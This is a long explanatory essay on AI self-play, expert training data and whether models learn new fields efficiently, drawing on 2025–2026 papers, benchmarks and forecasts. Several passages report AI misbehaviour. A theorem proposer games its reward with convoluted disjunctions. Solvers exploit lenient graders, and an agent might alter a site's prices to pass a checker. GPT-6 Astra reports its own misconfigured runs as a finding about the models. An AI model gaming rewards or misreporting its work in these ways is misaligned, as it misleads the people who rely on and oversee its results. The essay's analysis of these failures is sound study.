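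A vote like this reinforces whichever answer the model already tends to give. Suppose the solver answers a yes-or-no question nine times, independently. If each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right 73 per cent of the time. If the chance is 40 per cent, the majority will be right only 27 per cent of the time, and training will usually teach the solver the wrong answer. The challenger makes this worse by favouring questions on which the solver's answers disagree, because the vote is least reliable on those.

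In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero and a successor, G-Zero, to compare them with their own system, in which a separate model judges the answers and also keeps training. The table adds the programming version of Absolute Zero, which was scored on different tests, so only the sizes of the gains are roughly comparable.

| System | Starting model | What judges the answers | Average score, before and after | When the gains stopped |
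|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | Python | 40.2, 50.4 | Still improving after 200 steps |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 Base, 4 billion | Majority vote | 44.9, 49.6 | Declined after round 2 |
| G-Zero | Qwen3 Base, 4 billion | Comparison of answers with and without hints | 44.9, 47.4 | Declined after round 2 |
| J-Zero | Qwen3 Base, 4 billion | A judge model that keeps training | 44.9, 54.4 | Still improving at round 10 |

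Other successors use more outside material. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to answer questions that the model writes itself, using facts from documents found by a search engine. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the challenger a few human-written problems and adds others to the solver's practice problems. *MM-Zero* (2026) extends the idea to questions about pictures, which the system also draws. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent on visual mathematics in three rounds. A 4-billion-parameter model gained less, probably because only about 40 per cent of its pictures rendered properly, compared with 70 per cent for the larger model.

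### Why the gains stop

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a loop for 200 rounds to see what goes wrong. They used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, based mostly on human mathematics problems. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote an easier, related one for practice.

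After about 4 million attempts by the solver, the proposer began producing long, convoluted theorems of the form "A or B or C", which were an easy way to earn its reward. These eventually made up more than 80 per cent of its output, compared with under 10 per cent of the original theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove some of them some of the time, which is all that a reward based on s requires, but practising on them did little to help it prove the theorems that mattered.

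Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. They multiplied the proposer's original reward by this score. By extrapolation, the solver would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. This difference of 1.6 points is small, given that the researchers treat anything below 1.1 points with caution. When they removed the Guide and stopped showing the proposer the unproved theorems, the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the theorems themselves.

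The solver can cause a stall too. Some training methods make it so consistent that it proves a given theorem on either every attempt or none. Then s is always 0 or 1, so the proposer gets no reward for any exercise, good or bad, and can't learn which are better. Another method kept the solver's attempts varied enough for both to keep learning.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way eventually proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The smaller model made about 1,900 attempts for every theorem on the list, counting attempts at practice theorems, so the result mostly shows what a small model can do with a lot of practice.

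People also helped more than the word "self-play" suggests. During a long trial run, the researchers read the theorems the proposer was writing, noted what was wrong with them and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise those faults. They could do this because they know what a sensible theorem looks like. In a field none of them understood, they would have needed an expert, or a model that already had an expert's judgement.

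### Whether practice adds abilities or brings them out

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, training on self-made tasks can't teach it a field that its pre-training left out. Researchers have tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. If it does, the trained model should solve problems that the original can't solve however often it tries.

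*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, is the best-known evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. The trained models did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts, often hundreds, the original models solved more problems. Andrew Zhao and Gao Huang worked on both this paper and *Absolute Zero*.

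For example, suppose the original model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of two problems. With one attempt at each, it solves 2 per cent of them on average, and with 256 attempts at each, it solves more than 99 per cent. Training then raises its chance on the first problem to 90 per cent and lowers its chance on the second to zero. The trained model is far more useful because it averages 45 per cent with one attempt, but it is slightly narrower because it can never solve more than 50 per cent, however many attempts it gets.

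*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that the Qwen results show learning. A Qwen mathematics model gained about 21 points on a standard test when rewarded at random, and about 29 when rewarded for correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Most of the Qwen model's improvement must have come from abilities it already had. The Absolute Zero and R-Zero experiments also relied mainly on Qwen models, and Absolute Zero's smaller gain with Llama fits the same pattern.

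Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia disagreed in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model solved some problems that the original model could not solve no matter how many attempts it was given. The clearest gains were on tasks where the original had been weakest, such as unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.

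The 2026 theorem-proving experiment supports this side, though less strongly than it first appears to. The loop with the Guide solved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. The researchers chose these theorems because ordinary training had failed on them, so it was bound to score zero, and it also had only half as many attempts. But the loop also proved more theorems overall than repeated sampling from the untrained model did, which is harder to explain if training only brings out what sampling would eventually find.

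The two sides probably disagree less than they seem to. If a proof has ten steps and the original model gets each one right one time in ten, its chance of completing the proof is one in 10 billion. The model could in principle produce the proof, but it would need far too many attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, its chance of completing the proof rises to 35 per cent. For practical purposes the model has gained an ability, but it did so by combining steps it could already sometimes do. If it never got a field's basic steps right, it would need some other way to learn them.

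### Starting from nothing

All of these systems start with a model trained on a large part of the web. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), mostly at Tel Aviv University and Stanford, removed the web data too in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They started with two small networks with random weights. One, the generator, writes programs in a very simple language, and the other, the learner, tries to predict each program's output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time. One early program starts at 1 and repeatedly adds 2, printing 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. By round 512, the generator had also found programs for Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers found no Fibonacci programs among 164 million programs chosen at random.

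Rewarding the generator for difficulty would have failed, because random noise is as difficult to predict as anything can be and teaches nothing. So the researchers rewarded it for sequences that build on what the learner has been managing to learn. Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward is

r = | g · (θ_past − θ_now) |,

where θ_now is the learner's current weights, θ_past is its weights halfway back through training, and g is the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the learner's error on the new sequence. A sequence that the learner has mastered has a gradient near zero. Noise has a large gradient, but it points in directions unrelated to the learner's progress. The reward is high only when the new sequence pushes the weights along a line on which they have already been moving.

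The researchers then tested the learner on real data without further training. The first two columns of figures in the table show a million-parameter learner's error in bits per byte. Guessing blindly among a byte's 256 possible values gives an error of 8 bits, and each one-bit reduction halves the number of values the learner is effectively choosing between. The last two columns show how much of the removable error disappears with each tenfold increase in computation, calculated from the published scaling exponents.

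| Data | Error after training on random programs | Error after self-play | Reduction per tenfold computation, self-play (%) | Same, training on real data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 | 25 | 10–20 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 | 28 | 14–21 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 | 44 | – |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 | 63 | 2–13 |

The learner had not been trained on any text or music, so any improvement is remarkable. On text, it was in effect choosing among about 40 values instead of 256, which is still much worse than an ordinary file-compression program. The DNA data contain only eight symbols, and accounting for this alone brings the error down to 3 bits, so the DNA figures are less impressive than they look. The rates in the last columns are also rough. Storing the same photographs with their colour values in a different order halved the image figure, to 14 per cent. The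 researchers also used the error on text and DNA to choose their training settings, though they never trained the learner on either.

The learner also picked up some ability to learn in context. When shown pairs of numbers with their sums, it copied at first, then its predictions became less certain, and by about the eighth example it began to add correctly. Learners trained on random programs showed little of this ability. More practically, self-play reduced the real data needed in later training by about a third. After self-play, a network of 24 million parameters needed 320 million tokens of sound recordings instead of 496 million before it stopped improving, and 421 million tokens of images instead of 588 million. Its final error was similar with or without self-play.

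Self-play can't supply facts. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish structure found everywhere, such as repetition and nesting, from information about one particular world, which has to come from that world. The researchers stress the same limit in Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026). Needing less real data would support the case for self-teaching, but a reduction of a third is tiny compared with the gap between how much data models and people need. Nobody yet knows whether the reduction would be greater in networks thousands of times larger.

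### Exploring a computer

A model can get new information without human teaching by acting and observing the results. Induction Labs, an AI company, tried this with a computer terminal, where a user types commands and reads the output. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), the model chose what to explore and reached up to five times as wide a variety of situations. The company used this experience to train a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond. The world model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal test that the company had kept out of the training.

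This needs no grader, because the terminal's actual response shows whether a prediction was right. But the comparison is between a specialist and a general model. The result would be impressive if GPT-5.6 Sol had also had a chance to explore the terminal, or if the test involved kinds of software the specialist had never tried. Otherwise, it mainly shows that a model gets better at predicting terminals with practice. Only the practice stage of training was free of human supervision. Also, a model that can predict what a command will do may not know which command a task requires.

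Terminals are also what Patel calls "grindable", because thousands of copies of a model can practise on identical machines. A trainee in a hospital pharmacy learns from the consequences of their actions too, but nobody would let a model try things at random there.

### The need for a verifier

Absolute Zero used Python to check answers, and the theorem-proving loop used Lean. A unit test takes seconds and costs almost nothing. It may take a lawsuit to find out whether a clause in a lease will hold up, and historians may argue indefinitely about an explanation of a war. In these fields, the proposer would have to invent both the task and a way to check the answer. Bailey and colleagues point out that they didn't have to do this with Lean, because any theorem stated in Lean comes with its own test.

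A slightly unreliable grader can badly distort training at the edge of a model's ability, where the loop is meant to operate. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer but also accepts 5 per cent of wrong ones. If the solver is right 10 per cent of the time, 69 per cent of the rewarded answers are correct. If it is right 1 per cent of the time, only 17 per cent are. Training then mostly teaches the model to make mistakes that the grader accepts, and as the model gets better at this, the grader accepts a larger share of its wrong answers.

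Byrnes objects that people developed mathematics for thousands of years without proof checkers, so a learner doesn't need a machine to certify each step, and an AI that does need one lacks something important. This is a good argument against treating verifiers as strictly necessary. Mathematicians did have other checks, though. They could see whether bridges stood up and whether eclipses came on the predicted day, and their rivals looked for errors. These checks were slow. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood didn't find the flaw until eleven years later. People still did most of the checking in their heads, and a self-teaching AI would need judgement as good as theirs.

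Bailey and colleagues similarly suspect that self-play could work with imperfect verification, since people set themselves problems and mark their own answers imperfectly. J-Zero tests this directly. It starts with an existing judge model and keeps training it on pairs of answers in which one should be better. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer should be better than the challenger's, since only the solver has practised answering. In the other, the challenger splits a question into parts, the solver answers each part, and the combined answer should be better than the solver's single attempt at the whole question.

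Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the same pairs. It agreed with the first kind of label 87.9 per cent of the time at the start and about 66 per cent later, as the questions got harder. It agreed with the second kind only 21.1 per cent of the time in the first round, because a weak solver gained nothing from splitting up a question, but 70 to 80 per cent of the time later. The system improved throughout, so a loop can tolerate many wrong labels.

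Continuing to train the judge helped, but less than having a decent judge to begin with. With a frozen judge, the system improved about as fast as the full system for three rounds, then levelled off. It finished 1.66 points lower on tests with definite answers, where it achieved about four-fifths of the full system's improvement, and 4.44 points lower on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, where it achieved about three-fifths. The judge had been trained beforehand on a large collection of preferences put together by people and AI systems, so this "zero data" system, too, relied on some important human material.

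The open-ended results are also hard to interpret because language models grade those tests. A system that learns to score well with one model may score well with another without producing work an experienced editor would approve. Chu and colleagues also decided when to stop training each system by watching for a fall in its average test score. In a field without tests, a decline like R-Zero's after the second round could go unnoticed, and training might continue.

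## What deployed systems and the market for expert data show

Most work can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can, so AI companies pay specialists to supply examples and grade answers. If models were becoming better learners, companies should need less of this material for each new skill. Outsiders can't measure that directly, but they can see how the market for expert data works and how well finished models do in fields that nobody obviously prepared them for.

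### How companies make and buy expert data

AI companies mostly buy expert data through suppliers such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit the specialists. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel recommends reading their job listings to see how narrow the work is. Some are for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, and others are for lawyers to write securities filings or consultants to write market research.

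To see how a rubric works, suppose a lawyer sets the task of reviewing the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. The lawyer might award five points for noticing that the largest customer can cancel if the company changes hands, three for estimating the lost revenue, and two for mentioning the problem on the first page. Another model then reads each attempt and decides which items it meets. An attempt that gets only the estimate wrong earns

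(5 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7.

The lawyer writes the rubric once, and the model can make thousands of attempts. The hard part is choosing items that a bad answer can't satisfy. With this rubric, a model might learn to warn about departing customers on the first page of every review.

Training environments take more engineering. To teach a model online shopping, engineers might copy a shop's website, fill it with products, ask the model to order the cheapest kettle that will arrive by Friday, and write a program that checks the order in the copy's database. They also have to test the checker, in case the model finds a way to change the price. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) describes near-perfect copies of sites such as Airbnb and Amazon, which companies use alongside many recordings of people doing common tasks.

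Testers need expert tasks too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark covering 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Fourteen specialised data companies made its 206 tasks, about 15 each.

Most suppliers are private companies, so the financial figures come from press reports and estimates. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge's 2024 revenue was more than $1 billion and Scale's was $870 million. In October 2025, TechCrunch reported that Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, or more than $500 million a year. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments within a year. Patel expects the industry's revenue to reach tens of billions of dollars soon.

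Growing sales of expert data don't show that models still need as much of it to learn each skill. A company that halved the data it needed per skill but taught ten times as many skills would buy five times as much data. The amount of data used per skill would be much better evidence, but companies don't publish it.

### How much of the progress comes from data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into increases in computation and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything that lets a model reach the same ability with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that "algorithmic progress" is a bit of a misnomer, because it includes better data. Millidge thinks better data accounts for a large part of it. He notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's much older Llama 2, but performs vastly better. He attributes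 this almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much more closely matched to the skills that people test.

Millidge compares the two models to two children taking an exam, one who wandered in from the jungle and one whose parents have drilled them for it since birth. The second child would get a far better mark even if both had the same aptitude. Similarly, models could keep scoring better on tests without becoming better learners. All this drilling reminds Millidge of earlier expert systems, for which companies paid specialists to help turn their knowledge into rules, and it made him expect human-level AI somewhat later than he had before.

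He calls his evidence "vibes" from working in the field and suggests a way to check it, which is to train old and new designs on old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small version of this experiment. The researchers took a publicly known training recipe and a public text collection for each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They measured each improvement by how much computation it saved:

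multiplier = computation needed before / computation needed after, for the same score.

With 10¹⁹ operations of training, the newer data alone multiplied efficiency by 12.0 and the newer recipe alone by 3.7. If these gains were independent, the two changes together would multiply efficiency by about 44, but the researchers' combined figure is 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. So the newer recipe multiplies efficiency by only about 1.25 for someone who already has the newer data, while the newer data multiplies it by about 4 for someone who already has the newer recipe. Data contributes more whichever change comes first, though the exact shares depend on the order.

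This supports Millidge's general point that data is important, but the study didn't test expert data or reinforcement learning. Most of the text collections were different selections from the same web crawl. The researchers also warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They think the main achievement of work on model design may have been to make very large training runs possible.

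MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers a rival explanation, attributing most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training to a few innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Most of the innovations tested reduced computation by less than a factor of ten combined. An experiment with 10¹⁹ operations would largely miss the gains that depend on scale, since leading companies' training runs are more than a million times larger. Both findings may therefore be right at their own scales.

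### How rivals catch up

As further evidence that data drives progress, Patel cites an Epoch AI finding that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only four months. A rival can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but can't see the company's training tricks that way. Patel infers that catching up would be harder if the tricks mattered most.

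Models can learn effectively by copying stronger ones. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to imitate records of stronger models repairing software. Before this training, it solved 24.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Imitating GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 50.5 per cent, raised its score to 46.6 per cent, closing about 85 per cent of the gap. Imitating the stronger GLM-4.6 instead, which scored 60.8 per cent, raised it to 49.5 per cent, closing about 69 per cent of the gap. This better version cost about $2,000 to make.

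So a company can cheaply copy much of a skill, though this student model fell further behind the stronger teacher. Size probably explains some of that gap, since GLM-4.6 has 357 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues say that students rarely outperform their teachers by much, and that companies at the frontier may have to rely on reinforcement learning because they have no stronger model to copy.

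But the four-month lag has other possible causes. DeepSeek followed o1 with a reasoning model in only four months, and seems to have caught up largely by reproducing a method, since R1-Zero needed no demonstrations of reasoning. Companies also hire one another's staff, read the same papers and can buy from the same data suppliers. And an open model may match a closed one on well-known benchmarks while remaining further behind on ordinary work.

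One way to test Patel's inference would be to check whether rivals fall further behind when a company keeps a model for its own use than when it sells the model. They should if they depend on copying its answers. Even if he is right, this would show only that a model can gain a lot of skill from another model's answers. People also learn from watching experts, and a much more efficient learner would presumably need fewer answers.

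### Why inefficient training can pay

Spreading the cost of training over many uses can make up for a lot of inefficiency. Suppose a company wants to teach a model a clerical task that takes a person an hour:

- It hires 300 specialists for 200 hours each at $100 an hour, which costs $6 million. Engineering, checking and computation cost another $6 million, for a total of $12 million.
- Training one person takes 500 hours at $40 an hour, or $20,000. The company therefore spends 600 times as much to train the model.
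- The person does the task 5,000 times before changing jobs. The training adds $4 to each task, so each costs $44 including an hour's pay.
- The model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 10,000 each time. At the prices for GPT-6.2 Astra in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, that costs 80 cents.

Each use of the model saves $43.20, so the training pays for itself after about 280,000 uses. If customers use it 10 million times in total, training adds $1.20 to the cost of each task. This assumes that the model's work is as good as the person's and that nobody has to check it.

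The calculation changes for a skill that only one office needs. If the office uses it 10,000 times in total, training costs $1,200 per use, and hiring a person is much cheaper. So a model has to learn the particulars of one workplace efficiently, or somebody has to make the training much cheaper.

SERA is an attempt to make it cheaper. Ai2's *Open Coding Agents* (2026), which announced the method in January 2026, describes it as a way to adapt a model to a private code base without engineers writing tests or examples. It works like this:

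1. A program picks a function in the code and tells a teacher model, vaguely, that there is some kind of problem with it. There are 51 kinds to choose from.
2. The teacher explores the code, makes a change, and writes a request for that change as a colleague might have written it.
3. In a new session, the teacher sees only the request and tries to make the same change.
4. The researchers compare the two versions. If P₁ is the set of lines changed the first time and P₂ the set changed the second time, the overlap is r = |P₁ ∩ P₂| / |P₁|. They keep second attempts with an overlap of at least 0.5, along with a filtered selection of first attempts.
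5. A smaller model trains on records of these sessions.

About 8,000 records, costing $1,300, were enough to adapt the 32-billion-parameter model to one code base. On problems from Django, a web framework, it scored 52.2 per cent, against 51.2 for its 110-billion-parameter teacher. It scored 51.1 against 48.9 on SymPy, a mathematics library, but only 37.1 against 43.5 on Sphinx, a documentation tool. The differences on Django and SymPy are small enough to be due to chance, so it is safer to say that the model matched its teacher on those two.

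At $1,300, the training in the example would pay for itself after about 30 uses, so an inefficient learner could be practical even in a single office. But the 8,000 records were still a lot of material. If each were near the 32,000-token limit, they would total about 256 million tokens, more than the number of words Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood.

The experiment partly supports each side of the dispute about new fields. Training on even 16,000 records from other code bases didn't bring the student up to its teacher's level on Django, so data from Django itself still mattered. But a model made that data, and nobody who worked on Django had to write any. More surprisingly, strict checking didn't help. Shen and colleagues found that the student learned as well from records with no overlap at all as from verified ones, perhaps because even a failed repair shows how to navigate the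 code.

Django, SymPy and Sphinx are public projects that were probably in both models' pre-training data, so a private code base would be a harder test. The teacher could already solve half the Django problems. The method would be much less useful in a laboratory where no available model could read the slides.

### Robots and proteins

When a model shows an unexpected skill, outsiders rarely know whether it was trained for that skill, because companies seldom publish a full account of their training data. The skill may come from learning quickly, from applying older skills, or from training data that the company bought without announcing it. Robotics is a good example, because until recently it was one of the fields in which AI lagged furthest behind people.

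The usual way to train a model to control robots was to collect demonstrations. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recounts that in 2023 Google took a language model that could process images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could control an arm. Patel had used robotics to illustrate how inefficiently AI learns, since even millions of hours of demonstrations hadn't produced robots that could do complex, open-ended work. But soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, people found that it could control robots directly by specifying where the gripper should move. It briefly ranked first on a robot benchmark, ahead of models built for robotics.

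OpenAI had promoted the model for using computers and designing 3D objects, and its better spatial reasoning may have carried over to robots, which would be a gain from wider training. But OpenAI also employs roboticists, so the training may have included robot data. Williams reports that Astra had to pause for seconds between movements. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, said, "Currently it's not very useful," but added that its abilities had shocked people.

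Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) comes closer to testing fast learning. Models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes, each in a different scene. It could carry only the notes and code it wrote into the test, which used ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

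GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

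Five practice episodes is about as much experience as a person might need, and a model that then succeeds in a different room hasn't just memorised the first one. But it may have needed little practice because it already knew how to do most of the task. The best results came on tasks where the model could work out an answer and then make precise movements, and the worst came with loose cloth and awkward dishes. The software between the model and the robot also matters. Anthropic found that earlier models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

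Progress on physical robots has been fast too. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF, in which models used a two-armed robot to attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent. The newer model spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models now hold the first two places in its index of robot-control systems. On precision tasks, the leading systems made no measurable progress in the year to August, but the leader's odds of success then rose 21-fold in three months.

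The fast rise is compatible with the recent models having had either little robot training or a lot. If they had little, the results are some of the best evidence that broad training can make a model capable in a field without much data from that field. If OpenAI and Anthropic both bought large amounts of robot practice in early 2026, the results show only that the known method of training on a field's own data works.

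Protein design raises the same problem, and specialised software did part of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that designed proteins by reasoning and writing general-purpose code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. In the reported laboratory tests, 35 of 322 candidates (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a program built for protein design, had reported 19 per cent, though the two experiments weren't run side by side.

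Success varied greatly between targets. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 hits on one protein and one on another. It also lists computer tests in which OpenAI's models beat specialised programs. For instance, GPT-6.2 scored 93 per cent at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, while DiffDock-L scored 50. OpenAI acknowledges that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmarks. All five laboratory targets are also well-studied proteins for which other teams had already designed binders, so the model's training data may have included a lot about what binds to them.

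A general model can therefore do useful work in a specialised science, which is impressive even with help. But biology has many published papers and public databases, so the result doesn't show that the model learned protein design from a small amount of material.

### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). People compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The July figures come from Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), and the November figures from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

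| Results published | Model | Projects done at least as well as a professional (%) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent | 2.5 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 21 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. This is strong evidence that AI's progress extends beyond mathematics and programming, but it shows little about learning on the job. Each project is separate, and the index doesn't measure whether an agent does better on its tenth architecture project than on its first. The kinds of work in the index are also public, so companies can buy practice material for them. Either wider training or better general skills, such as checking one's own work, could explain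 the whole rise.

Epoch AI's test of models on its staff's tasks depends more on one workplace's habits. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards they apply to employees. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the rubric items on average. All of the work would still have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

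Two of the failures are particularly relevant to self-teaching. Hong and colleagues showed Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one. Its chart was cluttered, while a staff designer's was simple. It had the examples a newcomer would get but didn't pick up what made them good. In the other case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on some models and set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, and a system that can't recognise its own mistakes in this way would be a poor judge of its own practice.

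Models do better when someone can define the task clearly. Fable 5.1 became so reliable at making basic charts that Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates that work.

Newer models were available by November, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

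GPT-6.2 Astra's average was the same as its predecessor's in October, although it had doubled its predecessor's success rate with the two-armed robot. If the two rounds of Epoch's test are comparable, this uneven progress looks more like training on particular skills than a general improvement in learning, which should have raised both. Either could explain Fable 5.2's 17-point gain over Fable 5.1.

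### New mathematics

Some sceptics say that language models can only recombine concepts people have already worked out. If so, a model might master any field that has a good textbook but make no progress in one that still lacks its basic ideas. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are a good test of this claim.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

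These results don't refute the claim about recombination, since a new proof can be built entirely from old concepts. Most human proofs are too.

A result from November shows more clearly where the ideas came from. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm uses no randomness and takes time proportional to the number of possible links, a combination researchers had sought for decades. Bernard Chazelle came extremely close in 2000 by inventing the kind of new concept sceptics have in mind, the soft heap, which is a way of storing items that gains speed by letting some of them get slightly out of order.

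Khanna and colleagues wrote that the main ideas of the new algorithm were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention" (quoted in Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The three researchers describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying what GPT-6.2 Astra had produced. This is strong testimony, because researchers have every reason to claim credit for such a result, but it doesn't settle whether any of the ideas is a new concept, as the soft heap was. Mathematicians usually judge that by whether an idea proves useful for other problems, which takes years.

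Aaronson says that using AI like this has become standard in theoretical computer science. He also discusses Yupan Liu's AI-assisted result on quantum interactive proofs, in which a limited computer checks the claims of a far more powerful one. The result would have been a top one of 2025, but Aaronson had almost forgotten it among all the others days after it appeared.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude makes the strong form of the sceptical claim hard to defend. If the proof only recombines known concepts, then recombination was enough to solve a problem that the best human experts had failed to solve since 1859, and we learn little about its limits by calling it "only" recombination. If the proof contains a new concept, the claim is false, unless Alpöge supplied that concept himself.

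Outsiders don't know how much of the models' mathematical training was expert data, so they can't tell how much material the models needed. OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems could help them estimate it. If the model succeeded about as often in branches of mathematics with few papers as in heavily studied ones, after allowing for difficulty, that would suggest it can do a lot with little material. If its successes cluster where the literature is largest, training on each branch probably still matters.

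## Forecasts and the route through automated research

An AI that can find a new algorithm for connecting the points of a network might also find a new algorithm for learning. Today's AIs, which learn new fields slowly, could then help create one that learns them quickly, and companies would no longer need to supply data for each field. Some forecasters expect this within a few years. Others expect human researchers to develop such an AI gradually, or doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

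### When forecasters expect a human-like learner

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel it would take "like 5 to 20" years to build a system that learns as well as a person, which means between 2030 and 2045. He expected existing methods to "go some distance and then peter out", but thought companies might still earn enormous revenue from them, so high sales wouldn't count against his view. He would be wrong if scaling up today's models produced a human-like learner.

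Patel's forecast from the following month is easier to check. He expects that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but will not have automated all knowledge work. He says that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of that work. Models have since gained several abilities that once looked like the last one needed, including reasoning and learning from a few examples, but each time jobs turned out to require something more. He expects that to happen again. The pattern is real, but it doesn't show how many abilities are still missing.

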